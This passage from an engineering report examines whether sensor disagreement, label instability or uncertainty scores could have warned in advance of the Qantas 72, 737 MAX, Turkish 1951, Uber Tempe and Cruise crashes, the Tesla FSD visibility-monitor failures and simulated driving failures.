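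#### Could the crew have used the warning?

The inertial fault message was the most usable signal. It existed at the time and came almost two minutes before the first dive. It was not unique to this failure, since Qantas had recorded 116 other events with an inertial or air-data fault message between 2003 and 2008. But a false alarm would have done little harm, because a crew that switched off one healthy unit would still have had two.

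The crew had no reason to switch off the air-data half. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau concluded that nobody could reasonably have expected them to do so, because no procedure called for it and nothing connected the fault to the flight controls. The signal therefore failed the fourth test, because the people in a position to act didn't know what to do in response.

Two other flights show how much that mattered. In September 2006, the same unit on the same aircraft had failed in the same way. The crew switched off its air-data half after about 30 minutes, when they noticed an intermittent fault light, and the aircraft never dived. After the October 2008 accident, Airbus told crews to switch off both halves of a unit whenever the inertial fault message appeared. On 27 December 2008, a similar unit on another Qantas A330 failed. The electronics gave no better warning than before, but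 the new rule allowed the crew to act on it, and they had the unit's air-data half off within 28 seconds.

That is a single success, and nobody knows whether the December aircraft would have dived without the new procedure. In 2006, half an hour of similar spikes had not caused a dive. Still, 28 seconds is far less than the two minutes available on Qantas 72, so the procedure would very probably have prevented that accident.

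### One dive in 28 million hours

In its safety assessment, Airbus had foreseen a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract, and classed it as hazardous. It had identified only one cause, two sensor units sending false angles at the same time, and estimated the chance at less than one in a billion per flight hour. Neither Airbus nor Northrop Grumman, which made the sensor unit, had thought of repeated spikes from one unit. Northrop Grumman's analysis covered known ways in which individual components fail, and this failure was previously unknown.

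Despite that omission, the A330 and A340 had a very good operating record. Qantas 72 was the only such event in over 28 million flight hours on these aircraft, a rate of about 3.6 per 100 million hours, while certification guidance allowed up to 10 for a hazardous event. The sensor fault appeared only three times in more than 128 million hours of unit operation. Even on Qantas 72, the comparison blocked nearly all of the spikes.

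The exposure figure also provides a count of uneventful operation, which most accident reports lack. It shows that the comparison worked across a very large number of ordinary flights, but it is weaker evidence about the rare fault, which the algorithm encountered only three times and failed to handle once.

Airbus's redesign removed the 1.2-second hold. The computers still average sensors 1 and 2, but they run additional consistency checks on all three values and check each one for oscillation. If a sensor's value keeps oscillating, the computers reject its unit's air data for the rest of the flight, and the warning system no longer issues stall warnings based on that data. The oscillation check computes something close to the number of spikes in flight, a signal that was reconstructed after the Qantas 72 flight.

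### The 737 MAX: two sensors, one in use

The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. A new function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) pushed the nose down when the angle seemed too high, but it relied on only one sensor on any given flight, so it could not compare the two. Each of the two flight computers had access to the other's sensor data but was not allowed to use it, according to Code7700, a pilot's technical website.

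Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board (DW, *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash*, 2019). Fortune (2018) reported that, in the flight data, the captain's sensor read more than 20° higher than the copilot's. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, was active only on the captain's side. MCAS acted on the high reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

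Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people (Albright, 2019, *Case Study Lion Air 610*). Its sensors disagreed even more. Soon after take-off, the left sensor went to 74.5° while the right one read about 15°. MCAS was again using the false value.

The aircraft was designed to display the message "AOA DISAGREE" if its angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10° for more than 10 seconds. Boeing acknowledged in 2019 that its software had mistakenly tied the message to an optional angle-of-attack gauge, so it worked only on aircraft with the gauge. Neither Lion Air nor Ethiopian had bought it. Boeing's engineers had discovered the error in 2017, before either crash.

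The case against MCAS relies unusually little on hindsight, because Boeing had set the threshold for the missing message in advance, at a disagreement of 10° lasting 10 seconds, and both flights exceeded it by a wide margin. The disagreement also began early enough to serve as a warning. It started at about the time of take-off, and MCAS, which could not operate until the pilots had retracted the flaps, first acted more than a minute later.

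A warning that the sensors disagreed might not have been enough if it went only to the pilots. Lion Air's pilots did not know that MCAS existed, and pilots' unions complained after the crash about how little information Boeing had provided. The Ethiopian crew flew after Boeing had warned airlines about the problem, and they still lost control after switching off the electric motor that MCAS used. But the crew who had flown the Lion Air aircraft the night before its crash met the same fault, switched off the motor and landed safely. Software that compared the sensors could have stopped MCAS before it acted, without relying on the pilots' response.

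The revised software does make that comparison, and Boeing set the limit for disagreement at 5.5°. According to a Boeing statement quoted in Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report*, MCAS now activates only if both sensors agree, and only once in response to a false angle. Pilots can always override it with the control column. Code7700 notes that most older devices for pushing the nose down in a stall already used two sensors, and stopped pushing if the two disagreed.

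### Turkish Airlines 1951: an impossible height

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam at about 1,950 feet when its left radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground, began to read −8 feet. The right altimeter was correct. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, used the left altimeter's reading unless that altimeter signalled a fault, but the altimeter had marked −8 feet as usable. The autothrottle therefore reduced the engines to idle, as it would just before touchdown.

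The autopilot, meanwhile, was using the right altimeter and continued the approach normally, raising the nose to stay on course as the speed fell. Two systems on the same aircraft were using height readings nearly 2,000 feet apart, and no component compared them. The stall warning came at about 460 feet, too low for the crew to recover, and nine people died.

The reading passes the first two tests easily. Almost any comparison between the altimeters would have caught a difference of nearly 2,000 feet, and even a single-sensor check could have rejected a negative height in an aircraft flying at approach speed with its wheels off the ground. Such an alarm would also have been correct on earlier days, because the same altimeter fault had occurred twice in the aircraft's previous eight flights, though the crews had coped.

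There was also time for a comparator to work, since the engines were at idle for more than a minute before the stall warning, and it needed only to stop the autothrottle from entering its landing mode. The crew could have done the same by pushing the thrust levers forward. They had clues, including a display showing that the autothrottle was in that mode, but they were busy with a late and hurried approach, and an automatic comparison would not have depended on their noticing.

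In both 737 cases, the sensor's output gave no usable sign that it was unreliable, so a system that escalated only on low confidence would have continued. A second sensor already on the aircraft could still have revealed the fault.

### The cost of more comparisons

Engineers reasonably object to adding sensor comparisons everywhere, because each extra sensor can also fail and a disagreement may shut down a function that was working correctly.

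Suppose a sensor gives a false but apparently valid reading once in 100,000 flight hours. A function that uses only that sensor will act on false readings at the same rate. If the function compares two such sensors and stops when they disagree, it will stop about twice in 100,000 hours. One of those stops will be a false alarm, because the fault is in the sensor that the function would not otherwise have used. But the function will act wrongly only if both sensors fail in the same way at the same time. The comparison is worthwhile if a wrong action does more harm than two stops. MCAS easily meets that condition, because pilots rarely need it and a wrong activation can destroy the aircraft.

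The objection is stronger where sensors can disagree without any fault, as on the 1991 test flight, when a comparison discarded the one correct sensor. The attempt to prevent that created the gap behind the Qantas 72 accident. More checking also takes computing time. After the accident, Northrop Grumman tried adding comparisons inside the sensor unit to detect mismatched labels and values, but they interfered with the unit's fastest tasks. It instead made an existing test stricter, so that two failures in a row would count rather than three.

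An alarm in flight may have been real even if engineers later find no fault on the ground, because turning the power off and on again clears some faults. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's interim report *In-flight upset* (2009) states that engineers found nothing wrong after most of the sensor-unit faults that Qantas crews reported, and that the units went back into service without further trouble. But the unit from Qantas 72 also passed extensive tests after the accident.

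The effects of a disconnection can also be mild. When the autopilot on Qantas 72 disconnected, the captain engaged the second autopilot, which used a sensor unit that was working correctly. The second autopilot began to return the aircraft to its assigned altitude, but the captain soon disconnected it because the procedure for unreliable airspeed required him to.

It can also be the start of an accident. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447, another A330, over the Atlantic. Messages transmitted by the aircraft showed that its computers had detected inconsistent speeds. The autopilot and automatic thrust disengaged as designed, which left the pilots suddenly flying by hand at night without reliable airspeed. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

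The downside of comparing sensors therefore depends mostly on what happens when they disagree. Stopping MCAS leaves the pilots with an aircraft they can fly normally, whereas disconnecting the autopilot at high altitude gives them a difficult job with no time to prepare. With a third sensor, the computers can often avoid both outcomes by discarding the faulty value and continuing, as the A330's computers did with nearly every spike on Qantas 72.

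## Driving: unstable object recognition before the Uber and Cruise crashes

In the aviation cases, each sensor measured one quantity, such as an angle or a height, so a second sensor could reveal that the first was wrong. A self-driving car has to work out what each nearby object is and where it will go, which no instrument measures directly. But the car does this many times a second, so it can compare each answer with earlier ones. If the answers keep changing while the object stays the same, at least some are wrong.

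Uber's test car in Tempe produced unstable answers of this kind shortly before hitting a pedestrian in 2018. A driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, did the same in San Francisco in 2023.

### From detection to braking

The software in both cars worked as a chain.

1. Detection: cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) register that something is there.
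2. Classification: the software labels the object, for example as a vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian.
3. Tracking: it links successive detections of the same object, which gives the object's speed and heading.
4. Path prediction: it uses the label and the track to estimate where the object will go over the next few seconds.
5. Planning: if the predicted path crosses the car's own, the car brakes or steers.

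Information about uncertainty can be lost between these steps. If the planner receives only "bicycle, moving along the left lane", it cannot take into account that the same object was labeled "unknown, stationary" a moment earlier.

### Uber in Tempe: a label that kept changing

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, the Uber car was travelling at about 45 mph in the right-hand lane of a street-lit road. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, away from any crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The table is based on the log in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

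| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Stationary after each switch, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
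| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was walking across the road, but the software never predicted that she would cross. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier tracked positions. It then could not calculate which way the object was moving, so it relied on the label. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and that an "other" object would stay where it was. A steady "pedestrian" label might have produced a crossing path based on her measured speed, but the software never gave her that label.

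The software labeled an object "other" when it could not classify it, so that label is the clearest sign of uncertainty in the log. Uber's software treated these objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. As a result, the car was less likely to slow down for an object in the next lane if the software could not classify it.

By 1.5 seconds before impact, the woman was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, steering around her was no longer possible, and avoiding her required harder braking than Uber allowed. The software therefore began its one-second hold on emergency braking, without alerting the operator. When the hold ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. Uber had not designed it to brake as hard as possible just to make a collision less severe. The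 car hit the woman at 39 mph, and she died.

None of this counted as a fault, because no part of the system had failed.

#### What the changes imply about confidence

No confidence values are on record, so the software's confidence has to be inferred from its labels. A label can change because two classes have almost equal scores, and a slight change in the data can turn 51% vehicle and 49% other into the reverse. It can also change between two confident answers, such as 95% vehicle and then 95% other. But the two labels can't both be right, so an object that spends half its time under each is correctly labelled at most half the time. The software's confidence was therefore either low or badly calibrated, and counting the label changes would have exposed the problem in both cases.

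A single change of label can be harmless. For example, an object may be labelled "other" at a distance and "vehicle" once the car is close enough for a clear view. A label that changes back is more suspicious, since the view should normally improve as the car approaches. Among the lidar labels, the first such reversal came about 3.8 seconds before impact.

### Would braking on the label changes have been soon enough?

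The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² every second. Suppose it had started to brake from 20 m/s (45 mph) under those limits.

- Reaching full braking takes 7/5 = 1.4 seconds. In that time the car covers 20 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³/6 = 25.7 metres and slows to 20 − 5 × 1.4²/2 = 15.1 m/s.
- Stopping from 15.1 m/s at full braking takes another 15.1²/(2 × 7) = 16.3 metres.

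The total is 42 metres, or 62 if the car first travels for one second with its braking on hold.

At a steady 20 m/s, the car would have been 84 metres from the impact point at 4.2 seconds and 52 metres away at 2.6 seconds. The true distances were slightly shorter because the car slowed a little before impact. The NTSB puts the car 243 feet (74 metres) away at 3.9 seconds, and the other distances in the table are estimates based on that figure.

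| Label change | Distance left | To spare after stopping | To spare if braking is held for one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| To vehicle, 4.2 seconds | 80 m | 38 m | 18 m |
| Back to other, 3.8 seconds | 72 m | 30 m | 10 m |
| To bicycle, 2.6 seconds | 48 m | 6 m | 14 m too few |

The change at 4.2 seconds was the second in the log, but the first was from a radar label to a lidar label, and the software treated the lidar detection as a new object. A counter that used only lidar labels would have reached its second change at 3.8 seconds, which was still early enough.

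The outcome for the change to bicycle is less clear than the last column suggests. The one-second hold applied only if the car could not avoid a collision within its braking limits, and at 2.6 seconds it still could. The car might therefore have braked at once, but a 0.3-second delay in the computer or the brakes would have used up the six spare metres.

Even 1.2 seconds before impact, Uber's limits on braking mattered more than the grip of the tyres. Police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres, and it had about 22 metres left. Any delay in the brakes would have led to a collision, but at much less than 39 mph. After the crash, Uber ended the one-second hold and let braking build up four times as fast, which by the same calculation cuts the stopping distance from 42 metres to 32.

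Volvo simulated how its own emergency braking, which was switched off during Uber's tests, would have responded. The system braked 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement, this slowed the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three the car hit her at under 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the real car was travelling slightly above 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system was meant to protect pedestrians. Still, the result shows that the car did not have to stop completely to avoid her.

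#### How often labels change on an ordinary drive

The calculation assumes that the software would have braked for an object that it did not yet place in the car's path. This is the weakest assumption, because the software would then have to brake whenever it changed the label of an object in a nearby lane twice. Neither Uber nor the NTSB published how often that happens in ordinary driving, so nobody outside the company can say whether the label changes before the crash were unusual.

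Even a low rate could cause trouble. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. If one harmless object per trip had changed label twice, the counter would have raised about 50,000 false alarms there before the crash.

False alarms on the road can also cause crashes. In a recall report, Cruise (2024) identified eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that may have been related to unexpected braking by its cars. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving cars, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not attribute those collisions to false braking, but they show why Uber would worry about it.

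A milder response would make false alarms less disruptive. If the car had started braking 4.2 seconds before impact, it could have stopped in time with a deceleration of under 3 m/s², less than half its limit. Uber could also have counted only reversals in classification, and only for objects on the road ahead. Whether that would have made the false alarms tolerable depends on the same unpublished rate. Uber reported no increase in false hard braking after it removed the one-second hold, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

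#### Who could have acted

An alert to the operator would probably have come too late. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system had warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. If she had responded as quickly to an alert 4.2 seconds before the crash, she would have had 1.2 seconds left to brake. She had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, but that assumes she was already watching the road. The label changes would have been useful mainly for triggering automatic braking.

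#### Was the situation novel?

Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks in Tempe. Uber trained its operators to expect these pedestrians, but its software's design did not account for them. If Uber's training data included such pedestrians, a novelty detector might not have flagged them as unusual. It might have been more likely to flag a person pushing a bicycle at night, but no one has published a test of a detector on the recordings.

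Uber reran the crash data through software from September 2018, which kept an object's tracking history and allowed for pedestrians crossing mid-block. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that this version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before impact, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The sensors had therefore collected enough information for software to recognise her and brake by then. But Uber's engineers already knew about the crash when they revised the software, so the test is weak evidence that they could have found the problem beforehand.

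The software's unstable object labels in Tempe were very probably a sign of uncertainty, and they appeared early enough for automatic braking. The software did not use them as a warning. It is unknown whether a novelty detector would have helped.

### Cruise in San Francisco: losing track of a person

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside pulled away from a green light beside a Nissan with a human driver. A woman walked across the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. It then moved forward 20 feet (6 metres) with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

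The main technical account comes from Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired. Cruise (2024) published a redacted version in a regulatory filing. Stanford CIS (2024) cautions that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that the technical analysis is heavily redacted. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the published timelines and reached conclusions less favourable to Cruise, though he had no data of his own.

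The car had tracked the woman correctly for over half a minute. While she was in its lane, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because the software predicted that she would leave the lane before it reached her. The prediction was right, but Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down or take other care near a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and that the extra speed left less time to react to anything unexpected.

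About 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit the woman, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. The software checked each path against the car's own route but not against the other path. The predicted collision was a less clear warning than the mismatched altimeters on the Turkish Airlines flight, because in a city the paths of people and cars often seem about to cross until someone slows down.

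A much clearer signal came when the Nissan hit the woman in view of the Cruise car's cameras, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. About a second after the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car's software began to lose track of her, and it classified and tracked her only intermittently until 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car's own impact. Meanwhile, the car resumed gentle acceleration. Koopman describes this loss of a person who had just been hit a few feet away as a "vanishing pedestrian."

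Exponent calculated that the last chance to prevent contact by braking was 0.78 seconds before impact, just as the woman landed in the lane. The software predicted an imminent collision at 0.41 seconds, and the car braked at 0.25 seconds because it detected that something occupied the space ahead. Cruise's software did not need to recognise the obstacle as a person, which made it more cautious than Uber's in handling unknown objects, but it braked too late to reduce the car's speed by more than 0.5 mph before impact.

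#### Could the car have foreseen it?

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the collision. Drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and braking would have taken another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. The total is at least 3.1 seconds, but the two impacts were only 2.9 seconds apart.

But a computer can respond faster. Exponent also wrote that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's impact. This is hard to reconcile with its own figure of 0.78 seconds, since the Nissan hit the woman about two seconds before that. When the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car was travelling at 17.6 mph (7.9 m/s) and was about 23 metres from where it would hit her. Braking at a moderate 4 m/s² would have stopped it in about 8 metres. Even with a half-second delay, it would have stopped more than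 10 metres short.

Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. Exponent accepts the car's acceleration towards a pedestrian because the software's prediction was confident, as if the software were highly capable. When the software misses a collision in the next lane or loses track of the victim, Exponent treats it as an immature system facing something unexpected. For reaction time, Exponent compares it with a human. Cruise's staff were even less willing to accept that the car should have anticipated the first collision. According to Luu's notes on an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, employees called a regulator's question about this an "insane hypothetical".

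Koopman has the better argument on this point. The car only needed to slow down when a vehicle beside it hit someone. It could have done so without predicting that the woman would fall into the next lane, which seems more predictable in hindsight than it was. A rule to slow down after such a collision would cause few false alarms because these collisions are rare. Exponent itself accepts that some drivers would have braked, and lists the car's failure to anticipate that she might enter its lane as a contributing factor.

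### Why the Cruise car moved again

The worst part of the failure began after the car had hit the woman. Its software classified each collision as front, rear, left or right, partly to choose a response. It located the contact from the object's tracked position just before impact. By then, little more than the woman's raised leg was in the lidar's view, and the tracked position was wrong, so the software registered a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the response to this side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane.

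The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not treat the car's position as a place to stop. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after impact and began moving again 0.05 seconds later.

Exponent found that the inaccurate position contributed to this response but the intermittent classification did not, because the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian. A counter of label changes, which might have helped in Tempe, would therefore not have prevented the dragging by itself, and the useful measure would have been uncertainty about where the person was.

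The public version of the analysis does not show whether the software computed such a measure. But the car had contradictory information. It had braked because something was in front of it, and a quarter of a second later it registered a collision at its side. A check that compared the two could have kept the car stationary until someone resolved the conflict.

The car contacted Cruise's remote assistance centre, and staff connected within five seconds of the impact. They could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already moving. Koopman argues that it should have waited for their guidance. He suggests that earlier criticism of stranded Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged the company to design cars that moved off so quickly.

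Keeping the car still after a collision would have caused little disruption. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the US road-safety regulator's investigation of Cruise, covers 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, of which only 5 ended in a collision. Staying still after each collision would have added only five stops, plus any caused by false detections of contact, whereas braking hard at every conflict could have caused many unnecessary ones. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur with this part of its software once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Such a rare failure is hard to find in road tests, but its rarity doesn't justify letting a car move before someone has checked what it hit.

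#### A fault warning with the wrong cause

The car stopped dragging the woman because of a fault warning. Its left rear wheel was spinning on her leg at a different speed from the other wheels. The traction control system reacted 3.8 seconds after impact. By 5.8 seconds, the mismatch had grown enough to put the car into a degraded state, which triggered a stop, and the car came to rest at 8.8 seconds.

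The diagnostic attributed the mismatch to a failed wheel-speed sensor, according to the Quinn Emanuel passage quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging a Pedestrian*. No sensor had failed, but the warning still led to the right action. Luu notes that without it, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet in search of a place to stop.

This was the same kind of check that protects aircraft. The four wheels of a car moving in a nearly straight line should turn at about the same speed, and this car's wheels did not. The check did not depend on recognising a person, which the rest of the software failed to do. The cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them after the impact.

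The fault warning still came late, four seconds after the car moved off, and the car took another three seconds to stop. Exponent describes this as an immediate stop, but Koopman notes that the timing fits a gradual one. The car's top speed while dragging her was 7.7 mph, and stopping from that speed in three seconds requires only about 1.1 m/s² of braking.

In San Francisco, the car's perception was uncertain both before and after the impact. Its tracking of the woman became intermittent over a second before the last chance to avoid her, but it did not brake until that chance had passed. After the impact, the software chose a response as if her location were certain, and only the wheel-speed check cut the movement short. Detecting the unusual events did not require a general novelty detector, because the car's cameras had captured the Nissan's collision and its sensors had registered that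 the car itself had hit something. According to NHTSA, Cruise stated that its updated software would have kept the car stationary after the impact.

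## Driving: monitors meant to notice poor visibility and unfamiliar scenes

In the Uber and Cruise crashes, the warning signs were by-products of software doing other work, but Tesla built a component specifically to detect poor visibility. Its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers and brakes under a human driver's supervision and senses the road only through cameras. As Tesla dropped radar, starting in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system" meant to recognise when conditions such as glare, fog or dust impair the cameras, and to warn the driver.

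This monitor has a narrower task than a general novelty detector. It only has to detect whether the cameras still show enough of the road, and its designers knew in advance which conditions to look for. A separate warning signal should therefore be most likely to work here.

### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA began investigating the monitor in October 2024, after reports of four crashes. By 18 March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. That day it moved to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage covering about 3.2 million vehicles. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in these crashes the monitor failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

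Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and the monitor had again detected nothing or alerted the driver too late. NHTSA found that in each of these additional crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

Any safeguard based on confidence will struggle with a vehicle that the software never detects. Object-detection software attaches a confidence to each object it finds. If glare hides a stopped car completely, the software has no object to give a low score, and its output looks the same as for an empty road. The warning has to come from the image itself. When the software detects a car ahead and then loses track of it, a safeguard has more evidence to use, because the car was there a moment ago and cannot have vanished. NHTSA does not say how many of the crashes were of each type.

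A general novelty detector might not have helped either. NHTSA describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common, and training data from ordinary driving probably includes many images with low sun. An image can therefore closely resemble the training data even when it doesn't show what the system most needs to detect.

We can't tell from the nine crashes how often the monitor fails, because NHTSA's documents don't include the number of correct warnings or the miles driven in fog or glare. NHTSA also believes that such crashes may be under-reported, because Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying them uniformly.

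#### Tesla's position

Tesla started work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. It told NHTSA that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time.

Tesla's engineers made that estimate by reconstructing the signal, and they knew how each drive had ended. "May have affected" is a weak claim, since an alert half a second earlier would affect a crash without preventing it. Even on Tesla's account, the new version would have made no difference in six of the nine. NHTSA is concerned about both the original monitor and the updated one. As of March 2026, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

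On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also said that a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. If that is true, the system would no longer need a monitor for glare, but the claim as NHTSA reports it does not cover fog or dust.

The company also relies on the driver as a safeguard. Its website states in small print that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. But NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, lists much less cautious public statements. Tesla posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes this has little reason to pay closer attention when the sun shines into the cameras. Tesla did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the March upgrade,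 according to CarPro's *Feds Upgrade Probe of Tesla Self Driving System*.

### Confidence thresholds and alert timing

The July letter is the best public source on how the monitor works, although it consists almost entirely of questions. NHTSA asks for the "confidence value" threshold that triggers each alert to the driver. For each of two versions of the monitor, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", it also asks for the size of the training data, the number of examples showing fog, glare or dust, and counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms.

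These questions imply that the monitor is a trained classifier with a threshold. If so, like the fitted detectors described earlier, it will probably detect the kinds of glare and fog in its training examples better than other kinds. Nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can yet say where Tesla set the threshold.

NHTSA also asks how long the system takes to recognise glare or fog after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert FSD disengages. For each crash, it asks for the time between the last visibility alert and the impact.

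For a car travelling at 65 mph (29 m/s) to stop before hitting a stationary vehicle, the alert would have to come at least 4.6 seconds before the car would otherwise reach it. This assumes that the driver takes 2.5 seconds to respond, the middle of the range that Exponent gave for an unexpected hazard at night, and that the car brakes at 7 m/s². The car would cover 73 metres before the brakes go on and another 60 metres while stopping, for a total of 133 metres.

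A visibility monitor should be able to do this more easily than the label changes in Tempe could, because it does not have to wait for a hazard. Fog and low sun often last for minutes, so a monitor that reacted to them could warn the driver or slow the car before any obstacle came within range. At 45 mph the same calculation gives 79 metres instead of 133. An alert immediately before impact loses the advantage of acting early.

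#### Alerts that drivers may not notice

In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why, and whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers. A quieter alert annoys drivers less when it is false, but a driver who is looking away is more likely to miss it. According to NHTSA, the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they needed to intervene.

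NHTSA also wants to know how many visibility alerts in each crash were "non-driver facing". The car would have recorded such an alert without showing it to the driver, much as some fault messages on Qantas 72 went only to the maintenance system. If Tesla's logs contain any of these alerts, at least some of the failures occurred because the system detected poor visibility but did not warn the driver.

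Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but on 6 August NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for one question, about the company's efforts to reduce false braking. NHTSA's published documents on the investigation include no confidence values for the nine crashes, so it is still unknown whether confidence was low beforehand.

### Replaying failures with an uncertainty score

Researchers have tried to answer the same question with driving systems whose internals they could inspect. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, 2018) recorded a driving network's uncertainty in a simulator until the car crashed. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared several warning scores on existing simulator recordings.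 *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022), a doctoral thesis written at the Technical University of Munich and BMW, used recorded disengagements, in which the automated system gave up control and a person had to resolve the situation.

| Experiment | Failures | Warning signal | Caught | False alarms | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michelmore and colleagues | Simulated crashes at about 15 mph | Disagreement among 128 runs of one network | 73% | 28% of ordinary moments | 3 seconds |
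| Grewal and colleagues | 265 simulated failures at 30 mph | Disagreement among ten networks | 88% | 23% of alarms | 3 seconds |
| Kuhn | Recorded disengagements | Separate predictor trained on past failures | Over 86% | Under 15% of uneventful cases | 7 seconds |

The false-alarm figures are not comparable across the rows, because a share of alarms depends on how common failures are in the test.

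#### Simulated crashes in 2018

Michelmore and colleagues used an end-to-end controller, a single network that turns camera pictures into a steering angle. To measure its uncertainty, they ran the same picture through the network 128 times, randomly switching off a small share of its units each time, and compared the outputs. This technique, called Monte Carlo dropout, is a less compute-intensive substitute for training an ensemble. The best warning signal was the same measure of disagreement that researchers use with ensembles.

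In five crashes described individually, disagreement peaked between 1.2 and 5.2 seconds before impact. The claim that the score predicts crashes up to five seconds ahead comes from these peaks, but nobody can tell which peak before a crash is the highest until the crash has happened.

The score first crossed the alarm threshold between 3.5 and 7.5 seconds before these crashes, but that is hardly evidence of an early warning. The simulator sent about six pictures a second, or about 42 in seven seconds. With a false-alarm rate of 28%, the score would cross the threshold on about 12 of them even if nothing were wrong.

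The researchers also chose the threshold and measured its performance on the same crashes. They rightly called the crash results preliminary. Disagreement tended to rise before the simulated car crashed, but an alarm based on the score would not have been usable.

#### A broader comparison in 2024

Grewal and colleagues studied a larger and more varied set of failures, in all of which the car left the road. One group happened in severe simulated weather or at night, and another in milder rain, fog or snow. The driving network had trained only in sunshine, so all of these conditions were new to it. In a third group, the weather was sunny but researchers had deliberately made the network faulty, for example by training it badly.

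That third group helps show whether a detector picks up errors or only unfamiliar scenes. SelfOracle, one of the existing detectors tested, learns to reconstruct images of normal driving and raises an alarm when it reconstructs a new one poorly. It caught 95% of the failures in severe conditions but only 57% of those caused by faulty networks in familiar, sunny scenes. An ensemble of ten networks caught 100% and 95%, respectively. Monte Carlo dropout caught nearly as many as the ensemble, but on average only 37% of its alarms were correct, against 79% for the ensemble.

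Failures were again harder to predict when conditions were only mildly unfamiliar. The ensemble predicted every failure in severe conditions three seconds ahead, compared with 79% of those in milder weather. Earlier work in this simulator had found that three seconds was enough to avoid a failure at 30 mph.

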